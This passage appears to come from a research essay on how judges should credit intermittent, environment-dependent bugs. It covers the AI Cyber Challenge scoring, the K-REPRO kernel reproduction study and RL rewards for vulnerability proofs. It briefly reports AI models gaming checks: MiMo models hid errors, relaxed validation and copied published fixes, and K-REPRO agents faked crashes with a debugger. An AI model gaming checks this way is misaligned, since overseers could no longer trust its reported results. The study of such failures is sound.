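A judge can often tell a hidden factor from chance by running the proof twice on each machine. If the machine decides the result, the two runs always agree. If each run is an independent draw with *p* = 0.2, they disagree 32% of the time, and the chance that ten machines produce no disagreement at all is only about 2%. So if a proof fails twice on two machines and never on the other eight, the judge should start comparing the machines. (If it never fails on any of the ten, he has learned little about the cause.)

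A random bug and one that depends on the machine pose different risks to the people who run the software. A random bug with *p* = 0.2 exposes everyone, though an attacker may need several attempts. If the bug instead appears on only one machine in five, an attack works the first time on those machines, and the owners of the others are safe from it.

Some of these factors are hard to identify even for a judge who looks for them. Sewell and Flur describe a reordering in which a thread's write takes effect before an earlier read has finished. Arm's rules allow this, but Sewell and Flur list only one of the Arm processors they tested as showing it. They attribute this to how processors handle corrupted memory. Server processors often need to report a memory error at the exact instruction where it arose, so they hold back later writes until the read is complete. A phone's processor may end the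 whole program instead, so it can let the write go ahead. Software has no standard way to find out which of these a processor does, though Sewell and Flur think one would be useful.

The factor may also be a single defective chip. Sewell and Flur suggest comparing several chips of the same model to rule this out. A failure that occurs on only one of them is poor evidence of a software bug.

### Declaring the environment

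A finder who wants credit for an environment-dependent bug should have to say where it appears. For the Linux driver flaw, that means the kernel version, the compiler and its options. For stale data on Arm, it means the processor model and the number of processors the test uses, because the bug will not appear on a virtual machine with only one. The AI Cyber Challenge offers a partial precedent. According to DARPA's guide, competitors who submitted a PoV had to name its harness, fuzzing engine and processor architecture, and its sanitizer where one applied. The organisers specified which build options they would accept. The final accepted only x86, but DARPA kept the architecture field so that later contests could add others.

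The finder should also show that people use the declared environment, since a finder could otherwise contrive one just to win credit. Good evidence might be the default settings of a Linux distribution, a vendor's installation guide or a cloud provider's standard machine. The environment need not be common, because a setting that one server in a hundred uses can still expose many servers. A bug in a rare environment is still real, though the rarity should affect how urgently the maintainers act and perhaps the size of the bounty.

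Finally, the judge must be able to build the environment, and this can take a lot of work. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, tested whether AI agents could reproduce 80 published vulnerabilities in web software. The agents often ran the attack code but failed to trigger the flaw, because they had not set up the surrounding services or the login correctly. A judge who treated those failures as proof that the bugs were not real would have rejected real vulnerabilities. Today's agents may well do better. The researchers prepared a container for each vulnerability, which packages a program with its supporting software and settings, and confirmed that the flaw appeared inside it. To keep the work manageable, they had first dropped every project larger than 30 megabytes, which cut their candidates from 744 to 224. A judge who accepts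 only bugs whose environments are easy to build may exclude a similar share.

A finder who has already triggered the bug is usually best placed to supply a container with the required software, which saves the judge most of the work. But a container does not include a processor, so the judge still needs an Arm machine to reproduce an Arm bug.

One objection is that judges cannot own every machine. A volunteer who maintains a small library may have only a laptop and some free use of a hosted testing service. If finders can require maintainers to get unusual hardware, each report becomes harder to refute, and maintainers already have more reports than they can read.

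Renting hardware solves part of the problem. Cloud providers offer Arm servers by the hour, and a bounty programme or an AI laboratory can afford a modest range of machines even if a volunteer cannot. The finder could also give the judge remote access to a suitable machine, although the judge would then have to trust a machine that the finder controls. An independent testing service with many kinds of hardware would avoid that, but somebody would have to pay for it.

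Software can stand in for some missing hardware. An emulator such as QEMU lets one kind of processor run programs meant for another. Sewell and Flur point out that conventional emulators do not produce every behavior an architecture allows, so failing to reproduce an ordering bug on QEMU is weak evidence that the bug does not exist. The herd7 simulator instead takes a few lines of code and calculates every outcome that a formal description of the processor permits. In Arm's tutorial, it predicts the stale read without running anything on an Arm processor. It suits small fragments better than whole programs, and it may miss some outcomes when the code contains loops.

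A simulator's result is also only as reliable as its description of the hardware. *Potential problem in qspinlock due to mixed-size accesses* (2025) is a Linux mailing list discussion about a lock that the kernel uses to keep processors from interfering with one another. Dartagnan, a program that checks code against such descriptions, had found that the lock could fail under Arm's rules. Arm then tightened the rules, Dartagnan stopped finding violations, and the kernel needed no patch. A judge who had credited the finding on Dartagnan's result alone would have paid for a bug that disappeared without any change to the code. A simulated failure is therefore a good reason to rent the real machine and test the code there, but a weaker reason to pay a bounty.

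A judge cannot test every environment and may reasonably publish a list of those they can. They should then record a bug from outside the list as untested rather than false. This takes no extra work, and it matters most when the verdict is used as a training reward. If a model gets the same score for a real but untested Arm bug as for an invented one, training gives it no incentive to look for real Arm bugs.

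## Deterministic reproduction as a condition for credit

In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, seven autonomous systems searched for bugs for about 143 hours without human help, and automated checks assessed each finding first. DARPA's scoring guide stated that proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) "must reliably reproduce the crash", and the organisers rejected those that did not. How much this rule hurt a team with a real but intermittent bug depended on the penalty for a rejected PoV and on how many times the judge ran it.

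### How the final scored a proof

For scoring purposes, a vulnerability was a flaw that let an input crash the program through one of the supplied harnesses. The organisers tested every PoV on an x86 build with the libFuzzer engine. A PoV that crashed the program reproducibly earned 2 × τ points, and any other PoV earned nothing. The time multiplier τ was

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time),

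so it fell steadily from 1 at the start of a task to 0.5 at the deadline. A task lasted twelve hours if it covered a whole codebase and six if it concerned a proposed change.

A patch could earn up to 6 points. Teams could also earn points by judging whether warnings from code-analysis tools were correct, and by submitting bundles, which state that a particular patch fixes the bug behind a particular PoV. The organisers added up a team's points for each task and multiplied the total by

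1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>4</sup>,

where *r* is the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones together. Because of the fourth power, a few mistakes cost very little. A team with *r* = 0.9 lost about 0.01% of its points on the task, and a team with *r* = 0.5 lost about 6%. At *r* = 0.2 the loss was 41%. DARPA meant this multiplier to discourage brute force, where a team submits guesses and leaves the judge to sort them out.

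A PoV counted as inaccurate if the organisers could not reproduce its crash, whether or not the bug was real. A PoV for a real race condition therefore counted as inaccurate if the crash did not occur during the judge's test. A PoV that crashed every time because of a mistake in the harness earned no points but did not count as inaccurate. Reproducible duplicates did not affect accuracy, so the Lacrosse team's accuracy did not suffer when its system broke down early and produced more than 1,200 PoVs for a single vulnerability.

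The guide does not specify how many runs make a crash reliable, but Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers ran each PoV 100 times by default. They mention this because of a bug in systemd, the program that starts and supervises other programs on most Linux machines. The input for this bug had no visible effect on the first execution and crashed the program on the second. Some competing systems executed their own PoVs only once, detected no crash, and discarded valid ones.

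The systemd bug suggests that the rule was much looser than its wording. The organisers cannot have required a crash on every execution, because the first execution never crashed. When libFuzzer runs a saved input 100 times, it normally does so inside one process, and a crash ends the series. If the organisers ran one such series for each PoV, they were in effect applying a retry rule, under which one crash in up to 100 executions was enough. Chromium's *Reproducing Crashes from ClusterFuzz* similarly tells developers to run a saved input 100 times in case the crash has "minor flakiness".

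### What an uncertain proof was worth

Suppose a team has four accurate submissions on a task, worth 20 points, and no inaccurate ones. It also has a PoV that crashes the program on 30% of runs (*p* = 0.3), and it can submit this early enough to earn the full 2 points. If the judge accepts the PoV, the team has 22 points. If the judge rejects it, *r* falls to 4/5, the multiplier falls to 0.9984, and the team has 19.97 points. The team risks about 0.03 points to gain 2, so submitting raises its expected score if the chance of acceptance is above 1.6%.

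That chance depends on how the judge runs the proof:

| Judge's test | Chance of acceptance | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| One run, which must crash | 30% | +0.58 |
| Three runs, all of which must crash | 2.7% | +0.02 |
| Five runs, all of which must crash | 0.24% | −0.03 |
| Up to 100 runs, one of which must crash | Almost 100% | +2.00 |

The penalty for a rejection is the same in every row, so the difference between a PoV that earns full credit and one that is not worth submitting comes entirely from the number of runs and what the judge requires of them. Under the 100-run test, a PoV that crashes once in 6,300 runs would break even. One that crashes once in 2,500 runs, like the session race under AddressSanitizer, would be worth submitting even though the judge would accept it only about 4% of the time.

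The last row holds only if the runs are independent, and 100 executions inside one process may not be. Suppose the 30% crash rate comes from the address where the operating system happens to load the program. All 100 executions then share one address, so either the first crashes or none does, and the chance of acceptance drops to 30%. A judge could fix this by starting a new process for each run, but would then miss the systemd bug, which needs two executions in the same process. The safest test is to start several new processes and run several executions in each.

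The penalty matters more for a team with a poor record. If the same team had four inaccurate submissions alongside its four accurate ones, another rejection would lower its score by 0.66 points, so the PoV would be worth submitting only if it had at least a 21% chance of acceptance. This seems a good feature of the formula, since it discourages careless teams from submitting doubtful proofs more than it discourages careful ones.

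A team with a clean record could also resubmit a rejected PoV. If the judge runs each submission once and the first five attempts fail before the sixth succeeds, *r* is 5/10 and the team has 22 × 0.9375 = 20.6 points, still more than the 20 it started with. A team willing to try up to six times would gain about 1.3 points on average, compared with 0.58 for a single attempt (if the attempts take too little time to affect τ). Resubmitting can therefore turn a one-run rule into a retry rule, so a judge who wants a strict rule has to limit resubmissions as well as count crashes.

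The team might do better to make its proof of vulnerability (PoV) more reliable before submitting it. On a six-hour task, a PoV loses about 0.17 points for each hour of delay. If an hour's work raised the chance of acceptance from 30% to 100%, the average gain would rise from 0.58 points to 1.83. A one-run rule therefore gives finders a strong reason to do work that a maintainer would otherwise have to do. Under the 100-run test, the team would have no such reason, because the judge would almost certainly accept the PoV as it was.

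### Fixes for bugs nobody has proved

Most of the points were for patches. In the semifinal, a team had to submit each patch against a PoV it had found itself. According to Zhang and colleagues, this disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing bugs but poor at finding them, so the organisers dropped the condition for the final. Someone still had to prove the bug, because the organisers defined each vulnerability by the accepted PoVs that exercised it, including those from every team and from the people who wrote the challenges. To score, a patch had to stop all the crashes those PoVs caused.

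If nobody had an accepted PoV for a bug, a patch for it could not score. Suppose a system reads the code of the web server in the session race, notices that nothing stops a logout from freeing a session in use, and adds the missing lock. The patch compiles, passes the tests and removes the flaw, but it counts as inaccurate, so the team in the example scores 0.03 points less than if it had not submitted the patch. The organisers treated a patch that built correctly but failed the program's functional tests as neutral, because developers routinely revise a patch after seeing the test results.

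The missed reward is much larger than the penalty. At full time value, an accepted PoV earns 2 points and its patch earns 6. A bundle that correctly links them earns half their combined value, or 4 more, for a total of 12. If the judge has a 30% chance of accepting the PoV, and no other team can prove the bug, the three together are worth 3.6 points on average. An overflow that takes the same effort to find and fix is worth 12, so a team choosing between them has an obvious reason to work on the overflow.

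The order of submission also affects the score. If the team in the example sends the PoV, patch and bundle together and the judge rejects the PoV, all three count as inaccurate and the team loses about 0.67 points. The team can avoid most of that loss by sending the PoV first and holding the patch until the PoV passes, since the organisers let systems ask for the result of a check during the round. Waiting slightly lowers the time multiplier.

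Three teams wrote patches for suspected bugs they had not managed to trigger. Zhang and colleagues note that such patches can fix vulnerabilities that are obvious in the code but hard to demonstrate, as many race conditions are. The teams were cautious and delayed submitting these patches. Theori's system held them for at least 45 minutes and took the success of its earlier patches into account. The system built by the team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse's waited until 30 minutes before the deadline.

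A patch for a bug that a team had no PoV for could still score if the organisers had one. In shadowsocks, a program for getting around internet censorship, the organisers had put the same overflow in five places within one large function. Three teams' systems fixed instances that they had no PoV for, and two of those systems could not normally write a patch without a PoV. They had recognised the pattern from the instances they could trigger. For a race in the original code that the organisers did not know about, a patch could score only if some competitor had triggered the race for the judge.

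### The finalists' accuracy

Zhang and colleagues obtained the competition's database and counted each team's accurate and inaccurate submissions, leaving out duplicates:

| Team | PoVs | Accurate PoVs | Patches | Accurate patches | Points lost to the multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 100% | 37 | 83.8% | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 31 | 90.3% | 24 | 79.2% | 0.6 | 219.4 |
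| Theori | 55 | 61.8% | 63 | 31.7% | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 35 | 80.0% | 60 | 23.3% | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 31 | 90.3% | 11 | 100% | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 45 | 91.1% | 4 | 75.0% | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 100% | 3 | 33.3% | 1.1 | 9.6 |

Judging by the percentages, the organisers rejected 38 of the 241 PoVs, 21 of them from Theori. They counted 103 of the 202 patches as inaccurate, so bad patches lowered the multipliers far more than unreproducible crashes did. For five of the seven teams, the multiplier took away little more than a point. But it decided second place, because Theori had about 227 points before the penalty to Trail of Bits' 220 and finished 8.7 points behind.

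The accuracy figures do not separate false claims from real bugs that failed to reproduce, so the 38 rejected PoVs cannot all be counted as race conditions that failed to trigger. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low accuracy of Theori and Fuzzing Brain mainly to bursts of invalid submissions on a few tasks. They suggest that the bad patches arose because the systems probably generated many in parallel without removing enough of the duplicates, which is unrelated to intermittent bugs.

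The table also leaves out every PoV that a system discarded before submitting it. Systems discarded PoVs for the systemd bug and for an integer overflow in the dav1d video decoder. AddressSanitizer does not check for integer overflows, so the dav1d proof worked only on a build with UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which checks for operations that C leaves undefined. Only the Trail of Bits system handled it. An AI system's own test can therefore be stricter than the judge's, and loosening the judge's rule will not recover bugs lost this way.

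The final was in any case a poor place to look for races. Its 48 scored tasks came from 24 open-source projects, which did not include the Linux kernel. FreeRTOS, a small operating system for embedded devices, was in the competition, but its task had no harness and so was not scored. The organisers wrote most of the scored vulnerabilities by hand, modelling them on past bugs. A typical libFuzzer harness also passes one input at a time to a single function, so two threads can rarely interfere with each other.

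Within those limits, requiring a runnable proof worked well. The systems found 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities in ten projects, and every team found at least one. Zhang and colleagues compared the results with ordinary fuzzing on many processors at once, and found that the competing systems had proved 22 of the organisers' vulnerabilities that fuzzing had not. Many of these required an input in a complicated format, or one that met a condition such as a particular encoding. That made them hard to find, but not necessarily hard to reproduce.

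### Crashes without a reproducer

The large fuzzing services have dealt with intermittent crashes for years, and they are more tolerant of them than a contest can easily be. When ClusterFuzz reports a frequent crash that it cannot reproduce, Chromium gives developers two options, one of which is to replay the fuzzing session with the whole collection of inputs the fuzzer had built up and wait up to an hour for the crash to recur. This sometimes works when the crash depends on state left by earlier inputs, which a single saved file does not contain.

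Alternatively, the developer can guess at the cause from the stack trace, write what Chromium calls a speculative fix, and check the crash statistics after a couple of days. If the crash has not occurred again for a while, ClusterFuzz closes the issue and marks it as verified. This evidence is stronger the more frequent the crash was before the fix. If crashes arrive at random, at an average of ten a day across Google's machines, the chance of two days without one by luck is about one in 500 million. If the average is one crash every two days, the chance is 37%, so two days without a crash are very weak evidence that the fix worked.

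Google's syzbot service, which continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel, reports crashes even when it has no reproducer for them. It automatically closes such a report if the crash stops occurring and nobody has acted on it. Many kernel crashes are hard to repeat on demand because the kernel handles so many things at once, so reporting only repeatable crashes would leave developers unaware of the rest.

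These services can tolerate unreproducible crashes because they run the same software continuously. ClusterFuzz reports such a crash only after it has occurred many times in a setting that Google controls. A PoV from an AI system has no such history. The finder may report that it crashed the program on 40 of 1,000 runs, but the judge has only the finder's word until somebody repeats the experiment. ClusterFuzz also earns no points for reporting a crash, so its operators have less reason to suspect that it manufactured one.

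Benchmarks for AI bug hunters mostly follow the contest's practice. *CRSBench*, from the Open Source Security Foundation, tests fuzzers, language-model agents and mixtures of the two on the same sanitizer-based harness, with the same resource limits. The PoVs a system finds then go to the patching stage. This makes the comparison fair and connects finding bugs with fixing them, but a bug that never produces a PoV doesn't reach the patching stage, so the system's ability to fix it goes untested.

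Benchmark builders often reuse bugs that OSS-Fuzz found. ClusterFuzz, which runs the fuzzing for OSS-Fuzz, did not report most of the crashes it could not repeat. The builders then normally drop any reported bug that does not reproduce on their own machines, since they could not score an attempt at it. A model could therefore get a perfect score on such a benchmark without being tested on a race condition. Unlike someone judging a new finding, the builders already have a patched version of the software. They can require an input to crash the old version but not the patched one, which excludes many spurious failures.

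The AI laboratories' practice in 2026 also relies on observable crashes. Anthropic included test cases with its Firefox reports and compared its own models by grading the crashes they produced. A model that correctly described a race condition but did not trigger it would have received no credit for the description. Requiring a crash is considerate to outside projects that receive reports, but it probably understates a model's ability to find bugs that are easier to recognise than to trigger.

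### The case for a strict rule

The most practical argument for requiring a crash on every run is that bad submissions take little work to reject. A strict judge can stop at the first run without a crash, so rejecting a worthless PoV takes one run, while a judge who allows 100 attempts has to make all 100 before rejecting it. The difference could be considerable when most submissions are bad, as they were at curl in 2025.

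Repeated runs often account for only a small part of the time needed to check a bug. Zhang and colleagues report that the final's projects took between 16 and 492 seconds to build. If an execution takes a tenth of a second, 100 of them add ten seconds to a build that may have taken eight minutes, and the judge can reuse the build for the next submission. The objection that repeated runs take too long is much stronger for very rare bugs. Nobody would want to run a slow program 10,000 times for every unsupported claim, but that is a reason to cap the number of runs, and the cap can be higher than one.

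Strict verdicts are also easy to audit. DARPA reserved the right to review every submission after the round, and an auditor with the same build and the same file should see the same crash. With an intermittent bug, the auditor will get a different count from the judge. For a PoV with *p* = 0.3, two accurately reported series of 1,000 runs will commonly differ by 20 crashes or more. But a difference of more than about 41 would occur by chance only one time in twenty, so an auditor can still check a judge's claim of 300 crashes. To do so, the auditor needs a complete record of the runs, including those without a crash.

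Another argument for requiring a crash every time is that it leaves nothing to dispute, which matters in a contest with prizes and even more in an automatic training loop. But a strict rule settles disputes only if everyone knows exactly what it requires, and "reliably" is open to interpretation. A PoV with *p* = 0.98 passes a three-run strict test 94% of the time, but a test that requires 100 crashes in 100 separate runs only 13% of the time. The teams that tested their systemd proofs once evidently understood the word differently from the organisers. Publishing the number of runs, and whether each one starts a new process, would prevent more arguments than the word "reliably" does.

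Requiring deterministic reproduction also protects teams other than the finder, because an accepted PoV in the final became a test that every team's patch for that vulnerability had to pass. Suppose a PoV exercises a real bug but also fails on one run in fifty for an unrelated reason, such as a memory shortage. If the judge runs it 100 times against a perfect patch, there is an 87% chance of at least one failure, and the judge will wrongly conclude that the patch does not work. One unreliable PoV could therefore lower several teams' scores. Running a PoV more times helps a real race condition get credit, but it also makes this problem worse.

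But the organisers could separate scoring a PoV from using it to test patches. They already used duplicate PoVs to test patches without awarding separate points for them. They could also award points for an intermittent PoV and either leave it out of the automatic patch tests or compare its failure rate before and after the patch, rather than requiring that it never fail again.

Maintainers benefit most from a strict reproduction rule. A crash that appears every time lets them observe the bug and then test the repair. This matters especially for AI-written patches. Zhang and colleagues gave the final's vulnerabilities to two simpler patching agents, one of them Anthropic's Claude Code, and had people review the patches that passed every automatic check. The reviewers found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches were wrong, as were 26 of the other agent's 57. Some suppressed the crash without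 fixing the cause, and others changed the program's behavior in ways the tests did not cover. Since so many patches were wrong even when a PoV was available to test them, maintainers have good reason to be wary of a patch that arrives without one.

That is a strong reason to ask for evidence, but a crash on every run is only one kind of evidence. Chromium's developers work from stack traces and crash counts when they have nothing better, and they would presumably rather have an unreproducible report of a frequent crash than no report. A volunteer with a laptop may reasonably prefer no report. The strict rule spares both of them some unwelcome reports, but it also keeps them from hearing about some real bugs, without giving them a choice.

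## Whether strict rules steer AI toward easier bugs

When a judge rejects a race condition because its proof works only some of the time, the finder may improve the proof, or may stop looking for races. If enough finders stop, the rule affects which bugs anyone searches for as well as which reports get through. This could happen faster with AI systems than with human researchers, since one training run or one set of instructions can shape thousands of searches. The argument has four steps:

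1. Intermittent bugs make up a material share of serious vulnerabilities.
2. Under a strict rule, an hour spent on an intermittent bug earns less credit than an hour spent on one that fails every time.
3. AI systems follow credit, because of how developers train them, choose between them or instruct them.
4. The mix of bugs that AI systems find therefore shifts away from intermittent ones.

The evidence gets thinner further down the list.

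### Races among exploitable kernel bugs

The clearest figure for the share of intermittent bugs comes from kernelCTF, a Google programme that rewards researchers for demonstrating exploits against the Linux kernel. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 kernelCTF vulnerabilities and classed 24 as race conditions. All 24 are exploitable, as is every bug in the programme.

The 24% figure may not apply to other software. Researchers choose which parts of the kernel to attack, and 84 of the 100 bugs were in networking or packet filtering, where threads that handle traffic run alongside threads that change the settings. A library that decodes one image at a time on a single thread is far less prone to races. The figure could also be too low for serious kernel bugs, because a researcher who finds a race that almost never works may not bother to enter it.

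*ARVO* (2024), which presents a collection of reproducible vulnerabilities, provides another rough estimate. It describes a trial on 100 kernel crash reports from Google's syzbot service whose code was still available. Each report came with a program that had triggered the crash before. 78 of the crashes occurred again, two kernels failed to build, and the other 20 ran without crashing in the time allowed. The paper describes these 20 as "typically race conditions". The trial left out syzbot reports that lacked such a program, which cover the crashes that are hardest to reproduce. Many kernel crashes are not vulnerabilities, though, so this is weaker evidence about serious bugs.

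A sanitizer catches many layout-dependent bugs on every run, so races are the larger problem for a judge who uses one. Races are clearly common enough to matter in kernels. They probably matter in browsers and servers too, since these also run many threads, but comparable counts are hard to find.

### What an hour of work earns

Suppose a finder takes ten hours to find either an overflow or a race, and each accepted bug earns one credit. The judge requires five crashes in five runs. The overflow's proof always passes, so the finder earns 0.1 credits an hour. If the race's proof has a probability *p* = 0.2 of causing a crash on each run, it passes with probability 0.2<sup>5</sup> = 0.00032, and the finder earns 0.000032 credits an hour. The finder would need to find 3,125 such races to expect one credit.

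A sensible finder would work on the proof before submitting it. Suppose that every two hours of extra work halve the chance that a run fails to show the bug. After *h* extra hours,

*p* = 1 − 0.8 × 2<sup>−*h*/2</sup>,

and the expected credit per hour under the strict rule is *p*<sup>5</sup> / (10 + *h*). A retry rule that accepts one crash in five runs gives quite different results:

| Extra hours | *p* | Chance of five crashes in five runs | Credit per hour, strict rule | Credit per hour, retry rule |
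|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.03% | 0.00003 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 8% | 0.006 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 33% | 0.023 | 0.071 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 59% | 0.037 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 0.975 | 88% | 0.044 | 0.050 |
| 14 | 0.994 | 97% | 0.040 | 0.042 |

Under the strict rule, the finder does best by spending about ten extra hours on the proof, but he still earns less than half of what he would earn from overflows. Under the retry rule, he should stop after about one hour, when the rate is 0.086. The ten extra hours would have been enough to find another overflow.

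Under the strict rule, it can make sense for a finder to abandon even a race he came across while looking for something else. He would earn at most about 0.099 credits an hour by working on its proof, slightly less than the 0.1 he gets from overflows. This result depends heavily on how quickly the proof improves. If one hour of work rather than two halved the chance of failure, he could earn almost 0.2 credits an hour by finishing the proof. If instead some condition outside his control kept *p* from rising above 0.5, the proof would have at most a 3% chance of passing, however long he worked.

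Overflows may also become harder to discover as AI systems find the easy ones. Once finding an overflow takes about 23 hours, the race pays equally well under the strict rule. The rule may then only delay the search for races, although developers keep introducing overflows in new code. A bounty programme could also remove the difference immediately by paying about 2.3 times as much for a race.

### K-REPRO and 100 kernel bugs

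The model assumes that a race takes no longer to find than an overflow and that the finder starts with a proof that works on one run in five. AI agents often fail to produce such a proof. Pu and colleagues built K-REPRO, a system to measure how well agents can prove known kernel vulnerabilities.

K-REPRO starts from the patch that fixed a vulnerability. It builds the kernel from just before the patch, with a sanitizer enabled, and starts it in a virtual machine from a saved snapshot. An AI agent reads the patch and the source code, writes a program meant to trigger the bug, runs it in the virtual machine and revises it if it fails. The agent can inspect the running kernel with a debugger but cannot search the internet. Each attempt could last up to ten hours, with no limit on cost.

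An attempt succeeded if the agent produced a proof and a report and the virtual machine's logs showed a kernel crash. Pu and colleagues accepted any kernel crash because one bug can cause several kinds, and it is hard to check with a script whether they have the same cause. They also inspected the stronger model's successes by hand and counted crashes that an agent had faked with the debugger as failures.

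They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 Codex at its medium reasoning setting and GPT-5.1 Codex Max at its extra-high setting. The results below leave two bugs of rarer types out of the breakdown but include them in the totals:

| Type of bug | Codex, medium | Codex Max, extra high |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds access, no race | 13 of 15 (87%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Use-after-free or double free, no race | 29 of 60 (48%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
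| Out-of-bounds access, race | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Use-after-free or double free, race | 4 of 22 (18%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |
| **All bugs without a race** | 42 of 76 (55%) | 49 of 76 (64%) |
| **All races** | 5 of 24 (21%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |

For either model, a gap this wide between races and other bugs would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. Some of the gap comes from the type of memory error, because almost all the races were use-after-free or double-free bugs, which were hard for the agents even without a race. But Codex Max reproduced 60% of these bugs when there was no race and only 27% when there was one, so concurrency also lowers the success rate.

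Pu and colleagues also found that use-after-free and double-free bugs remained harder than out-of-bounds bugs after they allowed for races. The adjusted odds of success on these bugs were 0.13 times those on out-of-bounds bugs for Codex and 0.20 times for Codex Max, and both differences were statistically significant. These bugs are probably harder because the agent has to follow an object's lifetime through distant parts of the kernel, whereas an out-of-bounds access mainly concerns one piece of memory and its limits. Any rule that gives credit for crashes will therefore tend to favour out-of-bounds bugs, even if it accepts a single crash.

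The published exploits for some of these bugs could have given the models an advantage. Both models' training data ended in September 2024, and Codex Max reproduced 52% of the bugs patched after that date, compared with 59% of the earlier ones. That difference could be due to chance. Races made up about 24% of both groups.

Neither model reached the ten-hour limit, so more time would not obviously have helped with the failures. Codex Max averaged 19 minutes per bug and never took more than 71 minutes, while the longest Codex run lasted about five hours.

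Repeating the attempts helped a little. In a second run on all 100 bugs, Codex Max reproduced 52, down from 56. It reproduced seven that it had missed the first time and failed on eleven that it had reproduced before, so it had now reproduced 63 bugs at least once. Pu and colleagues then retried the remaining 37. Codex Max reproduced one more on the third attempt and none after that, for a total of 64. These differences come mainly from the agent, which may understand a bug on one attempt and misread it on the next. They do not measure the reproduction rate *p* of a finished proof.

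To see why attempts failed, Pu and colleagues looked at 13 bugs that had a public technical write-up and that no configuration of K-REPRO had reproduced. The agent misunderstood the cause of the bug in eight cases, could not hit a short race window in two, and failed because of the kernel's set-up in three. Better timing alone would therefore fix only a few of these failures. Removing the debugger left Codex's success rate unchanged and lowered Codex Max's by one percentage point.

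### A gap in difficulty

K-REPRO's judge needed only one crash, so the gap between races and other bugs reflects how hard races were for the agents, not how strict the judge was. A strict rule would widen the gap. Pu and colleagues do not report how often each successful proof crashes the kernel, but suppose each of the seven race proofs from Codex Max crashed it with probability *p* = 0.5 per run. If a judge required five crashes in five runs, the chance of at least one of the seven passing would be about 20%. Most of the 13 out-of-bounds proofs would presumably still pass.

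The agents also could not choose which bug to work on. Each attempt began with a patch for one vulnerability, and an agent that got stuck could not switch to an easier one. The study therefore supports the claim that races take more effort to prove, but it does not test whether an AI system would avoid them if it could choose. It also skips the hardest part of bug hunting, which is finding the faulty code, because the patch points to it. Without a patch, a race might be even harder to find, or an agent might notice the missing lock quickly and then struggle to prove that it matters.

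### How credit reaches an AI system

Credit influences a model most directly in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely. Xiaomi trains its MiMo models partly this way. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), about 4% of the reinforcement-learning tasks are cybersecurity tasks, in which the model must reproduce a known vulnerability from OSS-Fuzz. The model earns the reward only if its input causes the right type of crash in the right function. Xiaomi wanted a check that was "accurate, deterministic, and cheap", and rejected AI judges because they can give different verdicts on the same proof.

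The check always gives the same crash report the same verdict, but a race can produce a report on one run and none on the next, or crash in a different function. OSS-Fuzz harnesses rarely let threads interfere with each other, so MiMo's training probably includes few races, but the method shows how such a system would treat one.

MiMo's training algorithm, GRPO, has the model make 16 attempts at each task, then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If all 16 score zero, the model learns nothing from them. Suppose a model writes a sound proof on one attempt in four. For an overflow, where a sound proof crashes the program every time, the chance that all 16 attempts score zero is about 1%. For a race where a sound proof crashes it in only one run in five (*p* = 0.2), the chance is 44% if the judge runs each proof once, and 99.9% if the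 judge requires five crashes in five runs. Under the five-run rule, the model would learn almost nothing from practising on such races.

Judging each proof on a single run would also make the training noisy. A typical group would contain four sound proofs of the race, and perhaps one of them would crash the program. Training would reinforce that one and discourage the other three along with the twelve bad attempts. Sound proofs would still earn more than bad ones on average, so the model could learn eventually, but it would learn faster from overflows.

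In this kind of training, the developer assigns the bug, so the model does not learn to choose easy bugs over hard ones. It would, however, become better at proving overflows than races. If someone later let it search a program freely, it might find more overflows only because it is better at proving them.

MiMo's coding tasks provide good evidence that models adapt to the details of a reward. When the reward depended mainly on passing tests, the models increasingly hid errors, relaxed validation and changed settings to suit the evaluation. Some obtained the published fix and copied from it. Xiaomi added another AI grader to compare attempts and withhold the reward from confirmed cheating, and models trained with it tended to write smaller and more precise patches. These results don't establish whether a reward can also change which class of bug a model pursues.

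Developers can credit a bug report without requiring a crash. *VULPO* (2025) uses an AI judge to train a model to detect vulnerabilities, and found that rewarding the model's reasoning about causes helped it learn more than superficial patterns. Such a judge could credit a race condition that never occurs during testing, but a persuasive account of a nonexistent bug might fool it. *Mastermind* (2026) instead gives a planning model graded feedback for milestones in reproducing vulnerabilities. An agent that understands a race condition but can't trigger it reliably could then get some credit, if some milestones measure understanding without requiring a crash.

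Credit can also influence which models developers build on or release. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects. According to the paper, developers have reported CyberGym results in the system cards, or safety and capability reports, for Claude, Kimi and GLM models. The benchmark covers memory errors in C and C++ that a sanitizer can detect, and the researchers reran each reference proof to confirm that it reproduced. As with other benchmarks built from OSS-Fuzz bugs, its results therefore give a developer choosing between two versions of a model very little information about how well either handles races.

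K-REPRO's results on another set of bugs show how much such a selection can hide. On 85 older kernel bugs from syzbot, K-REPRO succeeded 67% of the time, about as often as it did on the kernelCTF bugs without a race. Pu and colleagues attribute the higher rate on syzbot's bugs partly to the set leaving out many complex bugs that are hard to repeat. Only three of the 100 kernelCTF bugs were among those syzbot could discover. Testing K-REPRO only on the syzbot bugs would have given little reason to suspect that it struggled with races.

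Research on concurrency bugs also has to work without repeatable tests. *ConFL* (2026) tests how well language models can locate concurrency bugs in large open-source systems, such as the databases Presto and Trino. It leaves out comparison techniques that need test cases, because concurrency bugs "rarely have reliable test cases", and uses the developers' fix to identify the faulty method. This allows fair scoring without a crash, but only for bugs that developers have already fixed.

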